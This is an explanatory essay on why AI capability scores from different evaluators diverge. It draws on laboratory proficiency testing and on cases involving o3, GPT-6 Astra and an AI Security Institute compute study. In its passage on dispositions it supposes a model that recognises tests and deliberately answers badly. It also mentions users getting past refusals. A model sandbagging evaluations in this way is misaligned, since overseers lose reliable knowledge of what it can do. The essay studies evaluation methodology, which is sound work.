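# Why elicitation effort makes disagreement between AI evaluators asymmetric

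## Proficiency tests and capability scores

A capability score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that an AI model completes. The company that built the model usually publishes one, and government institutes and independent research groups often publish others, which frequently disagree. Chemists and medical laboratories have long had a similar problem, with several laboratories reporting different values for the same material. Their standard check is the proficiency test, in which laboratories measure the same item and an organiser scores each result against a reference value. A result well above the reference value counts against a laboratory as much as one equally far below it.

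That symmetry is harder to defend for AI models. A model's score depends partly on how much effort the evaluator puts into eliciting its abilities, so a low score may reflect only a weak effort, and the highest score may be the most accurate of the set. A high score can also be wrong, for example because the test answers leaked into the model's training data.

### Two scores for o3

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI presented early test results for o3, a model it had not yet released, in a broadcast that Willison (2024) covered live in *Live blog*. One test was FrontierMath, a set of unpublished and very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that runs AI tests and collects the results of others. Earlier models solved fewer than 2 percent of the problems. OpenAI reported slightly over 25 percent for o3, according to Meyer (2025) in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s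 critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. On 18 April 2025, days after o3's public release, Epoch AI published its own result, which Crouse (2025) put at about 10 percent in *OpenAI’s o3*.

Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's runs and could only list possible causes. Its methods page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, gives three. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, which is the software that runs a model as an agent and gives it tools, memory and instructions. It may have let the model use more compute on each problem. Or the problems may have differed, since an earlier version of FrontierMath had 180 problems and Epoch AI tested on a later set of 290.

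Some evidence supports the explanation from compute. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised its token budget (the amount of text a model may read and write on a task before the run stops) tenfold, to 1 million tokens, because models were increasingly running over the old limit. In April, o3 presumably worked under the old limit of about 100,000 tokens. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, pointed out in a comment under the essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that OpenAI's announcement of o3 had itself contained two scores, one of at most 10 percent and one of at least 25 percent. He did not know what produced the higher score, but he was fairly sure that the public had no way to get that performance out of the model.

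Glazer had also read the written reasoning of o3-mini, a smaller model for which OpenAI reported 32 percent and Epoch AI reported 11 percent. In the high-scoring run, the reasoning was extremely long, and the model used the extra length to catch its own errors and backtrack, as one would expect if the higher score came from effort. This makes the same explanation more plausible for o3, though it does not prove it.

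The model had changed as well. ARC Prize, a non-profit organisation that tests models on visual puzzles, tested both the December preview and the released o3. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the two were different models, with the released one tuned for chat and product use and limited to less compute. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the preview scored 76 percent with low compute and 88 percent with high compute, while the released o3 scored 41 percent on its low setting and 53 percent on its medium one. The scores are not directly comparable, because OpenAI had included 75 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the preview's training. OpenAI and Epoch AI tested different models, so some of the FrontierMath gap may not be a disagreement.

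Critics had a less charitable reading, because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 questions, owns them, and has access to the problems and solutions except for a holdout set of 50. A verbal agreement ruled out training on this material, but OpenAI had not answered Meyer's question about whether it had used its access when training o3. Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he also said, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout problems.

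Both figures come from retired versions of the benchmark, so results from a new test would not be directly comparable. Epoch AI released a second version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

### How a proficiency test works

A laboratory scheme settles most of these uncertainties before anyone measures anything. *The International Harmonized Protocol for the proficiency testing of analytical chemistry laboratories* (Thompson, Ellison and Wood, 2006) sets out the usual procedure in chemistry. An organisation called the provider prepares a batch of material, such as powdered food or water, and checks that it is uniform and stable enough for every laboratory to receive practically the same thing. It sends portions to the laboratories, which analyse them and report by a deadline, after which they may not correct or withdraw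 a result. The provider also determines an assigned value, its best estimate of the true content, and keeps it secret from the laboratories until the deadline. It then scores each result, shows every laboratory its own score alongside the spread of all the results, and offers advice to those that did badly. A scheme normally repeats this between two and ten times a year.

Laboratories can usually choose their own method, but it has to be the one they use for routine work. Thompson and colleagues rule out versions adapted for the test, because the purpose is to measure the quality of a laboratory's everyday results. An evaluator who wants to know the most an AI model can do has nearly the opposite aim.

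The provider turns each result into a z-score:

z = (x − xₐ) / σₚ

Here x is the laboratory's result, xₐ is the assigned value, and σₚ is the standard deviation set by the provider. The provider bases σₚ on how much uncertainty users of the results can tolerate, not on how widely the results scattered. A relative uncertainty of 10 percent is probably adequate for many environmental measurements, but someone pricing a shipment of gold-bearing scrap needs a much smaller one. If the provider used the observed scatter instead, about 95 percent of laboratories would get an acceptable score in every round, however poor the measurements were.

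The usual limits come from the normal distribution. If a laboratory's results are normally distributed around the true value with standard deviation σₚ, about 95 percent of its z-scores fall between −2 and 2, and only about 3 in 1,000 fall outside −3 to 3. Providers therefore treat a score between −2 and 2 as satisfactory. A score between 2 and 3 in either direction is questionable, though a single one is not a serious concern. If a score is beyond 3 in either direction, the laboratory should find the cause and fix it.

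Suppose that a water sample contains 10 micrograms of lead per litre and that the provider has set σₚ at 1. A laboratory that reports 13.5 gets a z-score of 3.5, and one that reports 6.5 gets −3.5. Both need to act, regardless of the sign, though the sign may help them find the fault, since contamination adds lead and careless preparation can lose it. The sample holds the same amount of lead whoever measures it, and mistakes can push a result either way, so better work brings a result closer to 10 whether it was too high or too low.

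All of this presupposes a sound assigned value. Thompson and colleagues describe several ways of obtaining one, which come down to four sources:

- Preparation to a known content. The provider adds a measured amount of the substance to a material that contains none and calculates the value from the proportions. This is fairly easy with liquids. In solids the added substance may sit more loosely than the natural one, which makes it unrealistically easy to extract.
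- A reference measurement. A specially qualified laboratory measures the material by a method with very small uncertainty. Alternatively, the provider uses a certified reference material, whose content is already on record, or compares the test material with one. Cost is the main drawback, and participants may recognise a certified material and look up its value.
- Expert laboratories. A small group of them carefully apply recognised reference methods until they agree. They can catch one another's gross errors, but the work involved is about the same as for certifying a reference material.
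- The participants' consensus. The provider takes the median of the reported results, or another average that resists outliers. This is the cheapest and most widely used source, and in chemistry it usually lands close to the other three, although it will follow the majority into a shared error.

### What an AI evaluator does

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and an AI evaluator must make many choices about how to run it. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI advises the model to plan its approach, lets it run Python code for up to 30 seconds at a time, and requires each answer as a short program. Once the model has used 660,000 of its 1 million tokens, it must submit an answer in its next message. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns none. Another evaluator could change any of these settings except the scoring and still report a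 result "on FrontierMath".

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* traces such choices through the whole process. Even GPQA-Diamond, a simple multiple-choice test of 198 science questions, has no standard procedure. Four public software packages for running it use four different prompts, and their default temperatures, which control the randomness of the model's answers, range from 0 to 1.0. These differences hardly matter on that test. When Epoch AI tried various prompts and settings on one model, the average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent, which is within the range of chance for so few questions. Tests in which the model acts as an agent are more sensitive to the set-up, and the choice of scaffold affects their scores the most. Evaluators also often reach the model through an outside company that hosts it. Some hosts return errors or cut answers short, and counting these as failures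 lowers the score for reasons unrelated to the model.

Many of these choices belong to elicitation, which is everything an evaluator does to bring out what a trained model can do. It includes prompts, tools, the scaffold, the token budget, repeated attempts and, where the test allows it, fine-tuning (further training, for example on similar tasks). According to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, an evaluator can prompt the model to break a task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, have it produce several answers and pick the best, or set several copies of it to criticise one another's work. The institute does this because a test without such help may miss what a skilled or malicious user could get from the model. It also describes elicitation as part science and part craft, with methods that carry over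 poorly from one model or task to the next. Two competent, honest teams can therefore get different scores when they test the same model on the same tasks.

Developers, government institutes and independent groups all run these tests. Developers know their own models best and usually have the most compute, but they have a commercial interest in a good result. Government institutes concentrate on risks; the AI Security Institute works on cyber attacks, autonomous systems and criminal misuse, among other areas. Independent groups include Epoch AI and ARC Prize, as well as METR and Apollo, which carry out safety evaluations in partnership with developers.

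Their purposes differ too. As Epoch AI notes, someone who wants to rank models can give them all the same standard scaffold, whereas someone who wants to know the most that the best models can do needs the best tools available for each. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that when a company wants its own tools used, an outside auditor should run the test both ways and report both numbers. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), ARC Prize reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on a newer set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-3, but only with a particularly powerful set-up.

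### Five evaluators and one model

Suppose someone applies the laboratory rules unchanged to such scores. Five evaluators test one model on the same 100 tasks and report 41, 44, 46, 47 and 68 percent. A provider takes the median, 46 percent, as the assigned value and sets the standard deviation for the test at 5 percentage points.

| Evaluator | Score (%) | Difference from 46 | z | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
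| A | 41 | −5 | −1.0 | satisfactory |
| B | 44 | −2 | −0.4 | satisfactory |
| C | 46 | 0 | 0.0 | satisfactory |
| D | 47 | +1 | +0.2 | satisfactory |
| E | 68 | +22 | +4.4 | action required |

Evaluator E fails by a wide margin. It would still have failed if it had reported 24 percent, with a z-score of −4.4. Chance is unlikely to explain the failure, because the standard error of a score near 46 percent on 100 independent tasks is only about 5 points.

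E may have made a mistake. Its grading software may have accepted wrong answers, or the model may have found the solutions online. But E may instead have built a better scaffold, allowed ten times as many tokens and spent a week finding prompts that suited the model, while the other four used default settings. If the definition of the capability permits those methods and E's successes are genuine, the model can do at least 68 percent of the tasks, and A to D have each understated its capability by at least 21 points. They would then agree with each other because they used the same defaults.

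The z-score cannot separate these cases, because its formula does not include how E obtained its result. Adding participants would reduce the uncertainty of the median (Thompson and colleagues want about 15 for a consensus, and this group has five), but it would not help if most of the new participants also used default settings. A laboratory with a z-score of 4.4 is usually told to find the cause of the deviation and remove it. If E did elicit best, following that instruction would mean discarding the better scaffold and reporting a less accurate number.

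## What a capability score is meant to measure

Whether the evaluator that reported 68 percent made a mistake depends on what the five evaluators set out to measure. "The capability of the model" can refer to at least four quantities. Depending on the quantity, a gap between two evaluators' scores can mean that one made an error or that one elicited less from the model, and sometimes the two evaluators do not disagree.

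The score s(m, e) is model m's average score over many runs under elicitation e, where e is one complete set-up. A model's answers vary from run to run, so the score from a single run is an estimate of s(m, e) that may be too high or too low by chance.

### Four quantities

The simplest quantity is a model's score under a fixed protocol e₀ that the evaluators have agreed on, written s(m, e₀). If two evaluators follow e₀ and report 44 and 60 percent on the same tasks, at least one has probably made an error, and the higher figure is as likely to be wrong as the lower. An evaluator that openly uses another protocol has measured a different quantity, so its figure does not contradict theirs.

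Someone who wants to know the most that a model can do needs the highest score that any permitted elicitation produces. Let E be the set of elicitation methods that the definition of the capability allows. Then

C(m, E) = sup s(m, e), taken over all e in E

Here sup, the supremum, is the smallest number that none of the scores exceeds. If one method is best, the supremum is the maximum score. A valid score comes from some method in E, so apart from chance it cannot exceed C. The gap C − s(m, e), called the elicitation shortfall, is never negative. Scores of 46 and 68 percent are therefore compatible. Both are lower bounds on C, and 68 percent is the more informative one.

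A single maximum score doesn't show how many tokens or dollars it took to reach. A capability curve does, by giving the highest score for each budget, C(m, E_b), where E_b contains the permitted methods that use at most b tokens or dollars. A larger budget only adds methods to this set, so the true curve never falls, but evaluators have to measure how steeply it rises. If one evaluator allows 100,000 tokens and another allows 1 million, they are estimating two points on the same curve, so their scores can differ without conflicting. If they allow the same budget and get different valid scores, the lower one falls short of the true maximum for that budget.

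The last quantity is what a specified user or attacker could obtain, C(m, E_u), where E_u contains only the methods available to that person. An evaluator will underestimate this value if it elicits less well than the user could, and overestimate it if it relies on something the user lacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for that model, reports that Astra scored 100 percent without its production safeguards on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The released version refuses to write such attacks, so the score overstates what an ordinary subscriber can get. It may be about right for someone who has stolen the model or found a way past the refusals, so a risk assessment has to decide which of these people to plan for.

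### Ability and trying

Philosophers have long distinguished what someone does from what they are able to do. A sleeping pianist plays nothing but can still play the piano. On the traditional view, called the conditional analysis, people are able to do what they would do if they tried. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses "competence" for having a capability and "performance" for successfully showing it. A benchmark run records performance, from which the evaluator infers competence.

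The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) apply the conditional analysis to AI in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* On their account, as *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* summarises it, a model has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A language model has no obvious equivalent of human effort, so evaluators have to use elicitation in its place. A model "tries" when the prompt makes the task clear, the tools work and the budget is large enough for the model to finish. The choice of E therefore determines what counts as trying, and two evaluators who both accept the account can still reach different verdicts on the same model.

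Objections to the conditional analysis have counterparts in AI testing. Someone with a severe phobia may be physically able to pick up a spider but unable to try. The analysis counts this person as able, which many philosophers find wrong. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests is in a similar position. The objection is weaker once the quantities are separated, because the model may have a high C(m, E) if E includes ways around the refusal, and a low C(m, E_u) for a user who knows none.

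Another objection concerns dispositions, such as the fragility of a glass. The philosopher David Lewis set out the simple account, on which a thing has a disposition if it would give the response when it met the stimulus. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) illustrates the difficulty with a conductive wire and a device that makes it dead whenever anyone connects a battery. The wire is conductive until then, but it fails every test. A model that recognises tests and answers badly on purpose would behave in the same way, so even its highest score in a large E could understate what it can do. Some philosophers now define an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying, but *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) argues that this definition has some of the same problems as the simple one.

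The word "reliably" also needs a numerical threshold. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as feasible for a model only if the probability of success stays above a set margin, which excludes lucky guesses. An average score can hide whether a model succeeds reliably, as a worked example in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) shows. A model attempts ten tasks four times each. At first it solves nine tasks on every attempt and the tenth on none, for a pass rate of 90 percent. If conditions worsen, the pass rate could fall to 60 percent because the model now solves six tasks on every attempt and four on none. The rate could also fall to 60 percent if the model still solves all nine tasks on some attempts but none of them on all four, for instance with three successes on each of six tasks and two on each of the other three.

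These two models have the same average, but their scores differ if E allows four attempts and one success is enough. The unreliable model returns to 90 percent, while the other stays at 60. OpenAI reports a gain of this kind on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, where Astra solved 88.0 percent of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2 percent within four. A user benefits from the extra attempts only if there is some way to tell which one succeeded.

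*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes another conception, which defines a capability by the model's internal computations, regardless of what the model tries to do. On this view, a model can add if it contains any circuit that performs addition, even if the circuit is never active. Such a capability could exist even if no prompt in E brings it out. Scores could not rule it out, so a researcher would have to look for it inside the model.

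### An average or a maximum

Jo and Wilson's *Position* (2026) asks evaluators to state openly which theory of capability they hold. The paper first appeared in 2025, and its central claim is that a benchmark score is an inference about a model, although evaluators usually present it as a direct measurement. Most of them rely, without saying so, on classical test theory, which psychologists developed for human examinees:

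observed score = true score + error

The error averages zero and does not depend on the true score, so repeated testing brings the mean score closer to the true score. A proficiency test in chemistry rests on much the same assumption.

Jo and Wilson argue that the wording of a question, the temperature setting and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message) can all shift an AI system's score in a consistent direction, rather than adding only random error. They therefore include a separate term for each of these influences in their equation for the score. To recover the true score, they assume that the effects of wording average out to zero over all the natural ways of phrasing a question. A model's capability on a question is then its average score over those phrasings.

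A capability score can measure a model's average performance across prompts or its maximum. Suppose three equally natural prompts give scores of 40, 50 and 60 percent. If capability is the average, it is 50 percent, and the best prompt overstates it by 10 points. If capability is the maximum over these prompts, it is 60 percent, and the other two prompts understate it. No experiment can settle which definition is correct, since both describe the same three results. The average is more useful for predicting how a model will serve users who phrase things in their own way, and the maximum is more useful for finding out what a determined user could get. The asymmetry between high and low scores comes from choosing the maximum.

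Item response theory takes the difficulty of each question into account, so two models with the same share of correct answers can receive different ability estimates if they failed on different questions. Cognitive diagnostic models assign each question a set of required skills. They allow for "slips", where someone with the skills answers wrongly, and "guesses", where someone without them answers correctly, so answers can understate or overstate skill. Jo and Wilson propose an Evaluation Card on which evaluators would record and justify the assumptions behind a score, but do not claim that any one theory is right.

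### Why the permitted methods need limits

The maximum is informative only if E has limits. In ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of small puzzle games, the player sees a grid of coloured cells, receives no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark, describes a harness (its word for a scaffold) that scores 100 percent on all the public games by replaying moves that humans made earlier. If E includes this scaffold, C is 100 percent for every model, even one that cannot work out the rules or the goal. Anyone who knows the answers to a fixed benchmark can build a similar scaffold. The best and worst models then have the same maximum, so it gives no information about either.

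An expert who tells the model each correct move would have the same effect as the recording. Smaller contributions, such as giving one hint, pointing out an error or choosing the best of several attempts, are harder to judge. The resulting score is real, but it measures the model and the expert together. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* applies similar reasoning to software. In one experiment, Astra could write and run its own code, and it built map readers, search programs and planners for the games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human participants had no such tools. A researcher studying how much a model helps a beginner would have good reason to test the two together, but would also need the beginner's score without the model.

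People can also put their expertise into a scaffold before the run. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general scaffolds with access to three public games, then tested the scaffolds on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 percent without a scaffold and 97.1 percent with one of these. On another game it scored 0.0 percent both ways. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the way the model received images and sent moves did not cause the zero on the first game, since the model could play it with a suitable strategy. The paper also rejects such scaffolds as a measure of general intelligence, because the scaffold's success did not carry over to the other game. This second conclusion depends on what ARC Prize wants to know. For someone asking whether Opus 4.6 can play the first game with the best software available, 97.1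 percent is the better answer.

Fine-tuning raises the same problem inside the model. Training on the test answers is the extreme case, but training on similar tasks can have much of the same effect. A developer can have a model invent puzzles like those in a benchmark, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this can produce millions of tasks, enough that the model hardly needs to adapt to anything new during the test. ARC Prize therefore tries to discount such preparation. A complete ban on fine-tuning would be a mistake for other purposes, though. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so an evaluator who wants to know what users could do with that model has to consider fine-tuning.

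A workable E excludes anything that carries information about the answers to the test tasks. It also specifies the budget, the number of attempts, what humans may do during the run, and the data for any fine-tuning. Evaluators can develop their scaffold on separate tasks and fix it before the test begins. They can also run the finished scaffold with a much weaker model. If the score hardly drops, as would happen with the replay scaffold, the scaffold accounts for most of the score.

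These rules don't settle every case. Advice to plan before acting, for example, helps on puzzle games but also on most other tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* objects to preparation that raises the score on these games without improving performance in any other domain, which suggests a way to judge such cases. By that standard, general advice is acceptable but a list of strategies for the games is not, and many scaffolds fall somewhere in between.

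### Where the model ends

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) explains why fine-tuning is harder to place than prompting. It describes any AI system by its partition, which groups all possible inputs into classes whose members the system cannot tell apart. A model that cannot distinguish two chess positions must give the same reply to both, so it will get at least one wrong if they have no correct move in common.

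Whether something changes a partition depends on what counts as the system. If the system is the bare model, its partition is a property of its weights. Prompts, scaffolds and tool results are then further inputs to the same model, while fine-tuning changes the weights and so produces a different model. On this reading, a maximum that includes fine-tuning is a claim about the models someone could make from m, which may be exactly what an evaluator wants to know if the weights are public.

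The boundary of the system being tested can also include the prompt, scaffold and tools. Changing the scaffold then creates a new system, just as fine-tuning does, so the five evaluators in the earlier example tested five different systems. Mahran leaves the choice of boundary to each study. Neither boundary determines how much fine-tuning to permit, because training on ten examples and training on ten million both produce a different model.

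Mahran also assumes that a larger elicitation budget adds distinctions between inputs and removes none. This is narrower than assuming that more elicitation never removes an ability, because drawing a distinction is necessary for doing a task but not sufficient. A program that copies its input tells every input apart but solves nothing. A model's score could therefore fall even if the assumption held. The assumption does not always hold, since Mahran notes that a different prompt can suppress a distinction.

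Let C(m, E) be the highest score that model m reaches with any method in E. If E′ contains every method in E and some more, C(m, E′) is at least as large as C(m, E), because the evaluator can still use the earlier methods. A single set-up with more instructions or more time can score lower, since extra instructions may distract a model and extra time may lead it to abandon a correct answer. An evaluator that runs only the most elaborate set-up can therefore miss the maximum.

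### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 measure efficiency as well as success. For each level a model completes, ARC Prize divides the number of actions in a human baseline by the number the model used and squares the result. A model that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1 percent for that level. A level the model doesn't complete scores zero, and later levels count more than earlier ones.

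In September 2026 ARC Prize tested Astra on its semi-private games, which are not public, with two scaffolds and six settings for how much the model should reason. The results, with the cost of each run, were as follows:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score (%) | Adapter score (%) | Standard cost (thousand $) | Adapter cost (thousand $) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 49.8 | 23.5 |
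| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26.1 | 17.3 |

The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (compaction). OpenAI designed these features for its own models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

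ARC Prize uses the two scaffolds to measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies on equal terms, and ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. The adapter tests how well a model performs with the features its maker built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, and it does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

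OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". A footnote says that its harness changes two settings "to better match real-world performance" and that the changes do not specifically target the benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for these changes two months earlier. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI says that it trains its models to work this way and uses the same settings in its products.

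This is a good argument that the Standard harness elicits less than these models can do, and ARC Prize's own results for Astra support it. But it does not justify OpenAI's launch table comparing Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW, which had repeated the comparison, later noted that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness.

If a capability score measures performance under a fixed protocol, 62.7 and 99.9 percent do not conflict, because they come from different protocols. If another evaluator repeated the Standard run at maximum effort and got 50 or 75 percent, the two evaluators would disagree, and either could be wrong.

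The highest score, 99.9 percent, is a valid score for C only if E includes the Provider Adapter. There is a strong case for including it if the aim is to find out what Astra can do, since the adapter's two settings contain nothing about the games and also serve other tasks. C is then between 99.9 percent and the maximum of 100, so the best Standard result falls short by 37.2 to 37.3 points, leaving aside chance. An evaluator can rarely estimate a shortfall this precisely, and can do so here only because Astra has almost reached the top of the test. If E allows only an interface common to all companies, the 99.9 percent score does not count, and the lower bound on C is 62.7 percent.

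With the Standard harness, the run at maximum effort was both the cheapest and the best, while the run with no reasoning effort cost almost twice as much and scored 35.2 percent. A model that reasons less per move may need more moves. Raising the effort from none to low also halved the score. ARC Prize uses a single run for each setting, so the small differences among the adapter results could be chance, but a drop of nearly 18 points is harder to attribute to chance. The true capability curve still doesn't fall as the budget grows, because someone with a larger budget can choose the cheaper run. If E includes both scaffolds, about $17,300 buys 98.6 percent and about $18,800 buys 99.9 percent. Every Standard run costs more and scores less, so all six lie below the curve.

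The performance a user could get from a model depends on the user's software. OpenAI recommends that developers use its newer programming interface, retain the model's reasoning and turn on compaction. For a developer who follows this advice, the adapter result is the better guide, and 62.7 percent is probably much too low. But 99.9 percent is probably much too high for a developer whose older application discards the reasoning after each request.

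## How far scores rise with effort

GPT-6 Astra's best results with the two ARC-AGI-3 scaffolds differ by 37 points, but they come from one model on one benchmark. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a range of models with far more tokens and attempts than evaluators usually allow. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger budgets raised scores by about 12 percentage points on some benchmarks and barely raised them on others.

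### The institute's study

The main experiment tested three successive releases from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 contains command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro contains tasks that require changes to real software projects. Humanity's Last Exam contains specialist academic questions, and HealthBench grades medical answers against criteria written by physicians. The fifth benchmark was a set of 12 public FrontierMath problems.

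McFadyen and colleagues added earlier AISI results from two cyber tests, which brought the total to 12 models. One is a suite of 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which the model must find a hidden string by exploiting a weakness in a system. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

Every model in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold. The team increased effort in three ways:

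- Larger token budgets. Each run could use between 5 million and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. The cyber tests allowed up to 100 million.
- Context compaction. Once a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary and carried on.
- Repeated submission. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, although the run ended early if a second model judged that at least three answers in a row were equivalent.

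Each model made five runs on each task without feedback, receiving the same acknowledgement after every answer. In another five runs, feedback showed whether each answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. Few users have an answer key, so the results with feedback may overstate the results users could get.

A run counts as a success if any of its answers is right, even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. The curve of score against tokens therefore can't fall.

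The table compares the top of the usual budget range with the study's own budget. Gains are averaged over the six models and both feedback conditions, and are in percentage points except on HealthBench, which has its own scale. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
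|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench shows a small gain mainly because its token budget grew by little more than a third. For the same proportional increase in budget, its scores rose almost as much as those on FrontierMath. Extra tokens raised scores very little on SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. The average gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam have margins of about ±11 and ±10 points, so they are a poor guide to how much any one model gains.

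AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 post, gives figures that look larger. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 percent on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, and by about 22 percent on maths and academic tasks, although the budget for Humanity's Last Exam was limited to 5 million tokens. AISI does not say whether these are relative gains or percentage points. The 22 percent must be relative if it comes from the same data, because scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by only 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. If the 25 percent is relative too, it amounts to about 13 points, since the models finished at around 66 percent on the two software benchmarks.

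The post and the paper are compatible, even though McFadyen and colleagues describe the software benchmarks as having little room for improvement. They measured from the top of the usual range, while the post starts from 1 million tokens. Published Terminal-Bench set-ups range from about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens, so two evaluators with ordinary budgets could get scores roughly 10 points apart. Readers often can't check for this, because 42 of 61 published sources on these benchmarks gave no token budget.

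### Where the curves flatten

If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is only a lower bound on what the same set-up could achieve with more tokens. To judge this, McFadyen and colleagues calculated how fast each curve was rising at the largest budget, B:

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Here y(B) is the score at budget B, and g is the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treated a curve as flat if g was below 1. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, a model that gained 0.2 points over the last doubling has a g of about 0.7, so its curve counts as flat. A gain of 0.5 points gives a g of about 1.7, so that curve counts as still rising.

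By this measure, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. No model levelled off on Humanity's Last Exam within the usual 64,000 tokens, but without feedback five of the six did before 5 million. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. On HealthBench, every curve was flat within the usual 16,000 tokens.

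Scores can level off for different reasons. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five models, seems to have levelled off because it had reached the limit of its ability. Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off after completing most of the attack.

A flat curve can also reflect the way the model spends its tokens. McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten separate runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. This raised the score from 42 to 61 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, and from 50 to 78 percent on HealthBench, where they set a pass mark. The HealthBench gain is probably too large, because the grading model's scores differed from the consensus of two stronger graders by a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. One mistaken pass in ten runs is enough to count a task as solved, so errors in both directions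 don't cancel out, although McFadyen and colleagues argue that they do. The grading of Humanity's Last Exam was much more dependable, with only one wrong answer accepted out of 2,186.

On the other three benchmarks, splitting the budget added only 3 to 6 points, and it helped only when the total budget was close to the maximum. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. An evaluator with a fixed budget therefore has to find out whether one long run or several short ones work better for each model and test.

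Repeated submission helped on all five benchmarks. The share of runs with at least one right answer rose between the first answer and the last by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on Terminal-Bench, 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25 points with feedback and 9 without it. Feedback made a smaller difference on SWE-Bench Pro and no statistically significant difference on the other three. Without feedback, most unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept repeating the same answer, so a larger budget alone would not have helped.

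All these results come from one scaffold and general-purpose methods, so McFadyen and colleagues consider their scores a conservative lower bound and expect that more elaborate elicitation could raise them.

### Long tasks and newer models

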